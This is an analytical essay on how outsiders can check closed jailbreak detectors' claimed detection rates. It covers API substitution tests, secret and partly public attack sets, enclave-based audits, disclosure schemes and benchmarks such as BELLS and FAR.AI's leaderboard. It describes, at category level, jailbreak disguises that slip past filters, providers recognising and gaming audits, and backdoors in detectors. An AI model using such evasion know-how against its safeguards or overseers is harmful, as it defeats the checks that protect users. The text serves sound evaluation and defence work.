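where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. They then shuffle the responses between the periods many times and recalculate $S$. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, they conclude that the two sets came from different systems.

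They compared this with two other methods by how well each distinguished 290 slightly altered models from the originals.

| Method | What the service must return | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Scores for the next token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of answers | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

Testing a detector takes far fewer resources when it returns scores, but only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did so. Closed detectors often return only a verdict, so an outsider will usually need a method that takes more resources.

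Partial substitution is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a model's answers with those of a compressed version of the same model, then tested whether the wording differed from the original model's. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents, and stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested. But it requires scoring the answers on the tester's own computer, so it doesn't help someone who has no copy of the detector.

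When a company introduces a new detector gradually, the change can also be hard to notice. If a fifth of all requests go to the new version, and the two versions disagree on 10% of the probes, only 2% of the verdicts will change. That is 10 out of 500, which an outsider could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

### Whether the provider can recognise a test

A provider could also treat a tester's requests differently from everyone else's. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send the matches to the model it advertises, and use a cheaper one for all other traffic. It could also substitute less often when the pattern of requests suggested an audit. They present this as a possibility and did not catch a company doing it. A detector's provider could similarly lower the threshold for well-known jailbreaks or for a particular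 customer, and a test that used only public prompts could not rule this out.

Their experiments do show that a system's own account of its identity is poor evidence. They instructed three other models to say that they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally did. Fewer than 5% of models' answers about details such as their size were right.

A provider can treat an outside tester's account differently without being dishonest. Hundreds of jailbreaks from one account look like an attack, and the provider may reasonably respond by suspending the account or checking its messages more strictly. The tester would then measure a detection rate that applies only to accounts already under suspicion.

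One precaution is to make the tests look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims for prompts that a provider can't distinguish from ordinary traffic. This suits harmless probes, but a working detector will distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. An outside tester can at least keep the items private until the test is over, mix the attacks with many more harmless requests, and randomize the order. Getting the provider's permission for a test within the next six months, without disclosing the day or the account, would also help. The provider then couldn't object to the test and would find it hard to prepare for it.

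The outsider could also compare the detection rates for public attacks and new ones of the same kind. A much higher rate for the public attacks might mean that the provider recognises them, or only that the developer trained on them.

The strongest protection needs the provider's help. Some processors have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program and model are running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced the number of tokens per second by only 2.9% for a small language model handling 64 requests at once. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The certificate would confirm that the detector ran with the stated settings, but not that those settings were sensible.

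### What a vendor could disclose

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş end with a checklist for reporting such tests, and developers already have the information that most of its items require. The invented entries below show what a vendor could report about a closed detector without revealing how it works.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 4.2, tested 5–7 October 2026, replaced on 12 November |
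| Threshold | The same in the test as in the product, for all customers |
| Possible verdicts | Allow, refer, block; referrals count as flags; 3% of harmless items referred |
| Text read | All messages and replies so far; no test conversation was cut off |
| Counting rule | One flag on any turn flags the conversation |
| Languages | English only |
| Chat model | Filter tested alone, so the model's refusals don't count |
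| Earlier requests | No effect on the verdict |
| Repeatability | 0.5% of verdicts differed when the test was run again |

The table leaves out the threshold's value and the maximum length of text that the detector reads. Attackers who knew the maximum length might push the harmful part of a conversation beyond it. An outsider doesn't need the exact limit if the vendor confirms that every test conversation fitted within it and gives the length of the longest one, so that the outsider can keep the new attacks shorter.

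The vendor could add a few hundred harmless items with their original verdicts, including some that the detector barely passed or flagged. The outsider could send these before any attacks. If many verdicts had changed, the outsider would know not to treat the new detection rate as a check on the old one.

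## Ways to test on attacks that stay secret

A complete list of a detector's settings doesn't give outsiders the attacks used to test it. Besides publishing label records, a company that won't publish those attacks can show them to selected people, or let someone else run the test and keep the attacks secret.

| Arrangement | Whom the public has to trust | What someone can check | What may leak | Main cost |
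|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label records only | The company, for correct labels | Whether new attacks of the same kinds give a similar rate | Tactics and sequences | Writing a new corpus |
| Redacted logs on request | The company, for the verdicts | The arithmetic | Reusable disguises | Redacting every log |
| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers | The company's verdicts, by a rerun | Everything, if one researcher is careless | Vetting and secure storage |
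| Private half held by an evaluator | The evaluator, for that half | The public half, by anyone | The private half, whenever it goes to a company's servers | Replacing used attacks |
| Testing body that runs the detector | The testing body | The rate on attacks that the company has never seen | Very little | Staff, computers and the company's cooperation |
| Test in a sealed part of a processor | The chip's maker and the cloud provider | Which program produced the result | Very little | Contracts and code review |

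### Redacted logs and vetted readers

A redacted log keeps the structure of a conversation but leaves out the dangerous parts. Young (2025) published the code and structured results of *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, a study of multi-turn attacks, but offers the conversation logs only in redacted form, with category labels in place of the harmful content. Researchers need credentials and must accept terms of use to get the logs.

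With similar logs from a detector test, a reader could recompute the detection rate and see which message triggered each flag, but couldn't rerun the test because the redacted text would differ from what the detector originally received. Jailbreaks are also hard to redact. The disguise is often harmless text, such as an invented job or a fictional setting, that an attacker can reuse with another request. A company that removes only the harmful request therefore publishes a template for new attacks. If it also removes the disguise, the log contains little more than a label record.

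Vetted researchers who receive the complete attacks can rerun them if they also have access to the detector. They may notice patterns that the labels don't show, such as 300 attacks being slight variations on five texts. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of groups that receive the attacks. If each of 20 research groups has a 2% chance of leaking them, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. Sharing with fewer groups is safer, though the company might then choose groups it expects to be friendly.

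### Keeping half of the test private

An evaluator can publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes the FORTRESS benchmark, which has about 1,010 adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, written by human experts. Scale AI has published 500 of them and keeps the others private so that developers can't train on the whole test. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

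FORTRESS tests models, not detectors. For each adversarial prompt, three language models judge the tested model's response by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether it would help someone do harm. The risk score is the average share of questions that most judges answer with yes. A separate over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

The same split would suit a detector test. Anyone could rerun the public half. To check whether the company had trained on the published attacks, readers would also need a separate rate for each half, which the FORTRESS ranking doesn't give. Scale AI describes the over-refusal score as a share of 500 harmless prompts. Every score would then be a multiple of 0.2%, but DeepSeek R1 has 0.49%. That fits five refusals out of about 1,010 prompts, so the score probably covers both halves. Someone who reran only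 the public prompts would have no published figure to compare with the result.

A private half also doesn't stay private for long if the evaluator tests closed products over the internet, because the developer's servers receive the prompts as readable text. MLCommons has this problem with AILuminate, its safety benchmark of 24,000 prompts. It keeps the official test private to stop developers from training on it, but according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can prepare with an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set. A developer who logged the practice test would have those prompts before taking the official test.

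The evaluator therefore has to keep writing new prompts. MLCommons (2026) lists the requirements for this, including a wide range of contributors, quality measures for each new prompt and for the whole set, and records that an auditor can follow. Without quality measures, a fall in the detection rate from one year to the next might only mean that the new prompts were harder.

### What FAR.AI publishes and withholds

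FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 based on attacks that it mostly keeps secret. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, most of them from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

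Running every attack on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model. Timm and colleagues therefore started with only eight requests per subject, which took 60,000 trials per model, and dropped an attack for any subject where it succeeded on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests on the same subject, then tried those that passed again on the full set of 72.

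| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These results suggest that a test rebuilt from labels can be much weaker or stronger than the original. Both sets of attacks draw on the same 67 techniques, but the share that worked on Grok 4.5 was twelve times as high when an expert chose the combinations. An outsider who knew only the list of techniques could have arrived at either figure. Recording the techniques used in each attack would reduce this problem, because the expert repeatedly used a small number of effective ones.

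FAR.AI has published the types of technique, the counts, two abridged transcripts and the error rates of its automated judge, which missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. In its chart of the most and least useful techniques, it replaced the names with numbers. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request an unredacted report. The companies received it before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Sharing it early was responsible, but it will make the same attacks a poorer test of the companies' next models.

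*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as a measure that anyone can check. The public can look up the ranking but can't rerun the attacks, so it has to trust FAR.AI. FAR.AI's red team also tests unreleased models for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol shared the best result. There is no sign that this work influenced the ranking, and a second tester with access to the attacks could make the connection irrelevant.

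The two zeros are also weaker evidence than they may seem. By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of all possible attacks could still be universal jailbreaks. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean around 300,000 jailbreaks. The announcement says that the result is not a certificate of safety. The zeros are also not detection rates, because FAR.AI measured a model's refusals and its filters together.

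### Sending the detector to the testers

For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested closed face-recognition products, submitted by their developers, on images the developers haven't seen. NIST scientist Patrick Grother told GCN (2018) that this reduces the opportunities to cheat. The closest parallel to a jailbreak detector is software that spots attempts to fool face recognition, such as by wearing a mask. AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers* reports that vendors send this software to NIST, which runs it on photos that only NIST can access.

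The programme has rules that a test of jailbreak detectors could copy. NIST publishes the interface that the software must use, and it tests each product as submitted, without adapting it to the test images. Before the real test, developers run their software on a small validation set and send in the output. In its fingerprint programme, NIST rejects software that doesn't reproduce this output exactly on NIST's computers. It has traced almost all mismatches to different Windows updates or build settings. For a jailbreak detector, this check would catch a wrong threshold before anyone used secret attacks to test it.

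Developers can submit to most of the face programmes only once every four months. This probably also limits how far they can tune their software to the hidden images by comparing the scores of many versions.

The method works even for material that nobody could release. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) sets out a test of face-recognition software on images from child-exploitation cases.

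A jailbreak programme would need to change one rule from NIST's face tests, which accept software that the developer doesn't use in any product. That is reasonable for research, but a vendor could submit a stricter detector than the one its customers get. The programme should instead require the version and settings in current use.

Vendors may also be unable to send the detector alone, because some detectors read the chat model's internal activity. Timm and colleagues recommend this kind because it can be harder to bypass than detectors that read only text. To share one, a vendor would have to hand over the chat model too, and few would agree to that.

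### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

In 2026, Google and several partners tried a way round this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on secret prompts. It took place in a secure enclave, another name for the trusted execution environments described earlier. The procedure works roughly like this:

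1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
2. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and signs a hash of the software running there.
3. Each side checks that the hash belongs to the software it expects, and only then uploads its model or its prompts.
4. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

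OpenMined's software coordinated a test of a Google model by two evaluators. AVERI, a non-profit, used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

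The guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip's maker work together, or if the chip's secrets leak. It was weaker in the pilot because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Under the original plan, each side could hide parts of its code as long as those parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this requirement would have been too much work, and AVERI accepted the test without that requirement. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing.

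An enclave could also run a company's detector on the company's own secret attacks and certify a detection rate of, say, 92%. But if no outsider has read the attacks, the certificate proves only that a certain program flagged 92% of the items in a certain file, and those items might all be easy to detect. An evaluator therefore has to read the company's attacks or supply others.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

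A permanent institution could collect attacks from many sources. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from users and researchers all year round and grade their severity by a common standard. It would tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem before publication. It would also pay and credit the finders, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

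The proposal responds to companies' current terms for accepting reports. Anthropic's bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's consent, and OpenAI's has a similar rule. A tester who found a low detection rate under such terms might be unable to publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. That description could be a label record.

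Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be true, since blocking one class doesn't stop attackers from finding another. Companies may also fear that acknowledging a report creates evidence for a later lawsuit. A clearinghouse can't force anyone to take part, either. For example, FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports on AI systems to CERT/CC, depends on the companies' willingness to engage.

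The proposed clearinghouse would pass every serious jailbreak to the affected companies and might host shared data for training their detectors, so the attacks could no longer serve as secret tests. Holding dangerous attacks back for testing would leave users exposed to them. The clearinghouse would therefore be more useful for repairing detectors than for measuring them. A store of working jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves.

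### Judging verdicts without reading the inputs

Secrecy can also protect users. Privacy rules may forbid a company's staff to read the conversations that its detector judges, so nobody can label the verdicts as right or wrong. CorrectGuard, a method by Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft, uses a separate model to estimate whether each verdict is correct. This correctness model receives an input $x$ and the detector's verdict $\hat y$, and estimates

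$$c(x,\hat y) = P(y=\hat y \mid x,\hat y),$$

where $y$ is the right answer. It learns from other data, which people are allowed to read and have labelled.

Faulkner and colleagues tested this on 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, planted instructions, other harmful requests and harmless text. They used three open detectors but treated them as closed, so the correctness model received only their verdicts. In each round they held out one dataset completely, prepared the correctness model on the other 12, and tested it on the held-out one. This imitates a move from public test data to unfamiliar live traffic.

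The baseline is a rule that always accepts the detector's output. It is right exactly as often as the detector, so any improvement over it comes from spotting the detector's errors.

| Detector | Detector's accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Fine-tuned smaller model | Noisy fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 points | +14.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | −0.5 |
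| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +3.1 |

The middle two columns give the best version of each method. The last column covers cases where not even a model may read the text. A program first removes personal information and converts the text into 3,072 numbers. Because other programs can partly recover a text from such numbers, the program keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and changes some of these signs at random. This protects privacy but removes most of the useful information. A company that published such signs in place of its secret attacks would not help outsiders much, but publishing the full numbers could reveal the attacks.

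The gains also varied between datasets. With GPT-5.4, the best version for Granite Guardian improved on 11 of the 13 datasets, but two of the three versions for Qwen3Guard improved on only six. One dataset on which Granite Guardian did not improve was OpenOrca, which contains only harmless requests. The gains may therefore not carry over to live traffic, which is also almost entirely harmless.

CorrectGuard can't replace a labelled test. A detector has only two possible verdicts here, so calling one wrong amounts to giving the other. The correctness model is in effect a second detector, and nobody will notice the attacks that both miss. Its errors also distort the accuracy estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 60% of a detector's wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones as wrong. If the detector's true accuracy is 92%, the model will flag 14% of all verdicts, so the estimated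 accuracy will be 86%. If the true accuracy falls to 85%, the estimate falls only to 82.5%. Someone who knew the two error rates could correct for this, but measuring them on the traffic in question requires labels.

The models that gave probabilities did no better at this. Even in the best case, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be right, but less useful for estimating overall accuracy. A company could use the ranking to send the most doubtful verdicts to a stronger detector, or to a person where the rules allow it.

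### Choosing a test for a 92% claim

If a vendor reports that its detector caught 460 of 500 secret attacks, or 92%, the right way to test that claim depends on what the attacks are about.

If the secret attacks concern biological weapons, the main check shouldn't rely on label records, because outsiders would have to write hundreds of new attacks and so create more of the material the vendor was trying to keep out of circulation. It would be better for a government institute to run the detector on its own computers. Its staff could read the 500 attacks, rerun them, and add 200 of their own that the vendor never sees. They would publish the detector's version, the two detection rates and the number of attacks in a few broad categories. The 40 missed attacks are the most dangerous part of the corpus, so the institute shouldn't reveal which tactics they used. If the vendor won't hand over the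 detector, the institute could run the same test in an enclave, preferably on a cloud the vendor doesn't own.

If the attacks only try to get a chatbot to write insults or spam, such precautions aren't worth the effort. Suppose the corpus has five variants each of 100 base requests. The vendor could publish all the variants of 50 requests, chosen at random, and give the rest to a university, with only label records for everyone else. It should split the corpus by request, because a detector trained on one variant may learn to recognise the others. Anyone with query access could rerun the 250 published attacks at almost no cost. The university would test the detector on its half only occasionally, since each test reveals the attacks to the vendor.

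A year later, the detector might catch 245 of the public attacks (98.0%) and 228 of the private ones (91.2%). If the verdicts were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. If verdicts on variants of the same request had a correlation of 0.4, it would occur by chance in about one in 30. The vendor has probably trained on the public half, so buyers should rely on the 91.2% figure.

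## What agreement and disagreement show about a closed detector

Suppose an outsider rebuilds a company's test from label records, and the detector flags 91% of the new attacks, compared with a published rate of 92%. This match alone is not enough to conclude that the detector works as claimed, and "works as claimed" can mean at least five different things.

### From a matching rate to a conclusion

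The argument has five premises:

1. The outsider tested the same detector as the company, with the same threshold and decision rule.
2. The two corpora are equivalent for this detector.
3. Both tests used enough attacks to distinguish the claimed rate from a noticeably worse one.
4. The labels are correct, so the items that both sides count as attacks really are attacks.
5. Nothing else explains the match.

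An outsider's detection rate can match the published one even when both the detector and the attacks differ from the originals, because the two differences can cancel out. Suppose the company has since changed the detector, which would now catch only 86% of the original attacks instead of 91%. If the outsider's attacks happen to be five points easier to catch, the detector will still catch 91% of them.

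Any number of replications can fail to reveal wrong labels if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose a tenth of the "attacks" in both the original study and the replication are really harmless crime stories. If the detector correctly ignores these and catches 95% of the real attacks, both studies will report a detection rate of 85.5%, which understates how well the detector works.

The requirement that nothing else explains the match is the hardest to check, because no list of possible explanations is complete. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found one such explanation while comparing safety filters. A small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests and led by a wide margin. A related model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests. After another model paraphrased those 380, the small model's detection rate fell to about 94%, while the other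 filters' rates barely changed. Only those 380 requests had changed, so the small model's detection rate on them fell by roughly nine points. If a company and an outsider both used a model related to the detector to write their attacks, their rates could match because the detector recognises that model's writing.

### Five claims

A company that publishes a detection rate of 92% might be claiming any of the following:

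1. The detector flagged 92% of the attacks in the company's test.
2. It catches about 92% of other attacks of the same kinds.
3. It does about as well on new kinds of attack.
4. It does about as well against attackers who adapt to it.
5. It does all this in the way the company describes, for example by tracking how a conversation escalates.

A replication gives direct evidence about the published number and about the rate at which the detector flags other attacks of the same kinds. It can't confirm exactly how many of the original attacks were flagged, but a large reporting error would probably make the replicated and published results disagree.

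Matching a closed detector's reported result is weak evidence of how it handles new kinds of attack. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of 1,364 jailbreaks collected from real users but none of 620 harmful requests written in simple codes. An outsider could have replicated the 93.1% many times with jailbreaks like those from real users without learning that the detector missed the coded requests.

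Adaptive attackers will look for attacks the detector misses, so it can catch a far smaller share of their attacks than of those in any fixed set.

### Two detectors with the same score

The company's account of how its detector works can be wrong even if the detection rate it reports is right. Suppose one detector flags conversations in which the requests become steadily more specific, and another flags stock phrases that often occur in jailbreaks, such as an assurance that everything is purely fictional. If the attacks in the company's test and the outsider's test contain both patterns, each detector could catch 92% in both tests.

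The difference would matter to a buyer because a detector that depends on phrases may fail as soon as attackers change their wording. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks do this while keeping the harmful intent. Such a detector may also flag innocent people. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

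To tell the two detectors apart, a tester can change one feature of the conversations at a time. The flag rates below are invented.

| Conversations | Detector that tracks escalation | Detector that reacts to phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks like the company's | 92% | 92% |
| The same phases on a harmless topic, without stock phrases | 85% | 2% |
| The same request in one message, with stock phrases | 8% | 90% |
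| The original user messages in a different order | 20% | 92% |

For the harmless topic, the tester might start with the history of cheese, narrow the conversation to one variety, and then ask for an exact recipe. This contrast is safe to publish in full, but it fails if the first detector flags escalation only when the topic is dangerous, because neither detector would then flag the conversations about cheese.

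Reordering the user's messages keeps their words the same, so a change in the flag rate can't come from the phrases. But if the detector also reads the chatbot's replies, those will change with the order. A scrambled conversation may also affect the verdict because it looks odd.

Fifty conversations per contrast would be enough to detect differences this large. If a detector flagged 46 of 50 conversations in the original order and 10 of 50 in the new order, the 95% confidence intervals would be 81% to 97% and 11% to 33%, assuming the conversations are independent.

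*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) varies the goal and the framing of its prompts separately. One harmless goal is to protect one's own work from piracy. In one version, the user wants help with a film script about a character who does this, and in another, a forum post for a documentary drama. A detector that flags these prompts but not the plain question is reacting to the framing.

Contrasts can rule out only explanations that somebody thought of. A detector that adds up the length of the user's messages might look like one that tracks escalation, because the single-message version is shorter as well as more abrupt. A detector may also flag a conversation only when it finds several features together, such as a dangerous topic, escalation and a stock phrase. Each contrast that removes one of them will then bring the flag rate close to zero. A tester who tried only the reordering would conclude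 that the detector tracks escalation, which is true but leaves out the topic and the phrase.

### Harmless requests in the form of attacks

Waibl and colleagues ran one such contrast on 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised filters, and others were general-purpose language models that they simply asked whether a text was harmful. For the jailbreak part, they took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and disguised them with 13 techniques. Each request received only one of the five psychological techniques, so it could appear in up to nine disguises. They removed 74 translations into less common languages that failed the quality checks, which left 6,406 items. Five dedicated jailbreak detectors and 14 general-purpose models judged these items.

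Two of the techniques hide the request in a list of harmless questions and answers, one at the end and the other earlier. The table shows the share of prompts flagged.

| Detector | Request last, harmful | Request last, harmless | Request earlier, harmful | Request earlier, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 92.6% | 41% | 91.6% | 49% |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 52.4% | 64% | 51.6% | 62% |
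| GPT-5.2 | 93.4% | 1% | 92.9% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 0% | 32.4% | 0% |

Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 had almost the same detection rates, so testing them only on attacks would make them look equally good. Lakera Guard flagged harmful requests about twice as often as harmless ones, but its results on the harmless requests show that much of its detection rate comes from the form of the prompt. LLM Guard flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones. That gap could be partly chance, since there were only 100 harmless prompts per technique, but there is no sign that LLM Guard detected the harm.

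Lakera Guard and PIGuard, another dedicated detector, flagged every request hidden in structured data, whether or not it was harmful. LLM Guard did the same with requests drawn as pictures made of text characters.

Mistral Large 3's detection rate fell from 88.2% to 32.4% when the harmful request was no longer the last question. Perhaps the model mostly judges the question it would have to answer next. The surrounding harmless questions may also have differed between the two versions, so the request's position may not explain the whole drop.

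Across four collections of jailbreaks, Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak form. The median false-positive rate on such requests was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the dedicated detectors react to the form of an attack rather than to harmful intent.

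How much these false alarms matter depends on who uses the product. They may matter little in practice if harmless users rarely write in the form of a jailbreak, but novelists do set up elaborate fictional scenes, and programmers do paste structured data. A detector meant to flag every jailbreak attempt might also be right to flag harmless prompts in that form. Both points are a fair defence of a filter sold as a detector of suspicious formats, but they don't defend a filter whose vendor says it understands intent.

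All the prompts in this test were single messages, and the jailbreak results come from one run with no real traffic. The test therefore provides little evidence about detectors that follow a conversation over many turns.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduced the test's predecessor, BELLS, in 2025. BELLS compared five specialised filters with six general-purpose models. Every model scored higher than every filter, though the lowest-scoring model beat the best filter by only a tiny margin. The "bitter lesson" was that general ability matters more than specialised training for detecting misuse.

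LLM Guard flagged 79.9% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the harmful questions asked directly. (The main results table swaps the headings for these two rates, as the breakdown by type of harm shows.) Its false-positive rate was 0.0%, because BELLS calculated that rate only on plain harmless requests and reported harmless requests in jailbreak form separately. In the 2026 test, LLM Guard's false-positive rate on the disguised harmless requests was 56.6%.

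Half of the BELLS score came from avoiding false positives, and a quarter each came from detecting jailbreaks and direct requests. LLM Guard therefore scored 0.70 out of 1 even though it missed nearly every direct request. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 0.50. Waibl and colleagues dropped the combined score and reported detection, false positives, speed and cost separately.

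The results support only part of the earlier conclusion. On plain harmful requests, the specialised filter Qwen3Guard did best, catching 94.9% with no false alarms on 300 harmless requests. The best general-purpose model caught 93.5%, which was not significantly different, but specialised filters typically answered about five times as fast. General-purpose models still did better on disguised requests. Two dedicated detectors caught 95.6% and 92.1% of planted instructions, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%.

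Newer or larger general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 25.6% of harmless requests in jailbreak form and detected 76.6% of attacks, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% and detected 77.7%.

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because some of the apparent progress in specialised filters comes from differences in what was tested. BELLS tested jailbreak detectors on direct questions, a task some of them were not built for. The 2026 study ran most specialised filters only on their main task, and many of those it tested on plain requests were not in the earlier study.

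### When the rates disagree

A mismatch, such as measuring 80% when the published figure is 92%, has more innocent explanations than a match does, because a harder corpus or a changed detector alone can cause it.

In an example with invented probabilities, an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the published 92% is right and that the true rate is 80%. The replication has an 80% chance of matching the published rate if that rate is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A match then makes the odds 8 to 1 that the published rate is right, and a mismatch makes them 4.5 to 1 that it is wrong. If the corpus is less reliable, so that a correct rate would produce a match only half the time, a match still gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour, but a mismatch gives only 1.8 to 1 against. A poor corpus therefore weakens the evidence from a failed replication more than the evidence from a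 successful one.

Outsiders should check their own work first, since this takes little effort and often reveals the cause. Waibl and colleagues compared their tests on plain harmful text with a run from about six months earlier. Eleven of the 44 detection rates had moved by more than two points. Eight of those changes came from their own scoring rules and settings. One was most likely due to an update by the vendor, and they could not explain the other two.

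With 240 of 300 attacks flagged, the checks could run in this order:

1. **Scoring.** The outsider rereads the replies and finds 12 error messages that the program had counted as misses. Without them the rate is 240 out of 288, or 83.3%.
2. **Chance.** If the company used 500 attacks and all the attacks are independent, the remaining gap of 8.7 points is about 3.5 standard errors. With a design effect of 3 on both sides, it is only about 2.
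3. **Version and settings.** The outsider resends the harmless items that the company published with their original verdicts, and stops if many verdicts have changed.
4. **Mixture.** Reweighting by the company's shares of each kind of attack raises the rate to, say, 86%.
5. **Difficulty within each kind.** An open filter catches 70% of the company's attacks and 62% of the outsider's. The outsider's attacks are probably harder, even where the labels agree.
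6. **The published rate.** Someone whom both sides trust reruns the original attacks.

In this example, the outsider should report that the replication neither confirmed nor refuted the 92%. Only the rerun could show that the company had misreported its result.

The outsider should set the order of the checks in advance and report every step, because anyone who stops at the first adjustment that makes the results agree can make almost any claim appear to hold. The outsider should also run the same checks after a successful replication, because an error that happens to produce agreement is just as serious as one that produces disagreement.

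An open filter can help interpret changes in a closed detector's results, even between two unrelated tests. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of direct harmful requests in the 2025 test, averaged over the types of harm, and 70% in the 2026 test. Its published weights are the same, so the new requests were probably somewhat easier for it. Lakera Guard's rate rose much more, from 66.5% to 89.6%, and its false-positive rate on plain harmless requests rose from about 10% to 20%. A stricter policy would raise both rates, but differences between the tests' requests may also explain the increases.

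### Whether outsiders need to see inside

Most of these difficulties come from black-box access, which lets outsiders send inputs and see outputs but not what happens in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access than this. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes a similar case for general-purpose AI models.

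The main argument against relying on outside tests is that a model can behave differently in different settings, and no such test can cover every possible output. Someone who can inspect the model's internal workings might find a weakness that shows up only in rare conditions, such as a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase. Such a backdoor in a detector would let chosen attacks through without affecting its published detection rate.

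Tlaie and Farrell distinguish several levels of access between black-box and full access. At one level the evaluator sees some internal values, and at a deeper one the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. One technique, concept erasure, removes a chosen feature from the model's internal representation of a text to see how the model's behaviour changes. It could remove the information about stock phrases from the imagined detectors' representations. If the detection rate then fell sharply, that would be much better evidence about the mechanism than any of the contrasts, provided the evaluator had found the right feature and removed nothing else.

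The obvious reply is that users only need a detector to behave well. If two detectors flag exactly the same conversations, a customer has no reason to care that one tracks escalation and the other reacts to phrases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum necessary for an informative audit. Such an audit doesn't depend on how the system works inside, and it produces evidence of what the system does in practice. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, among which Tlaie and Farrell include theft of the model.

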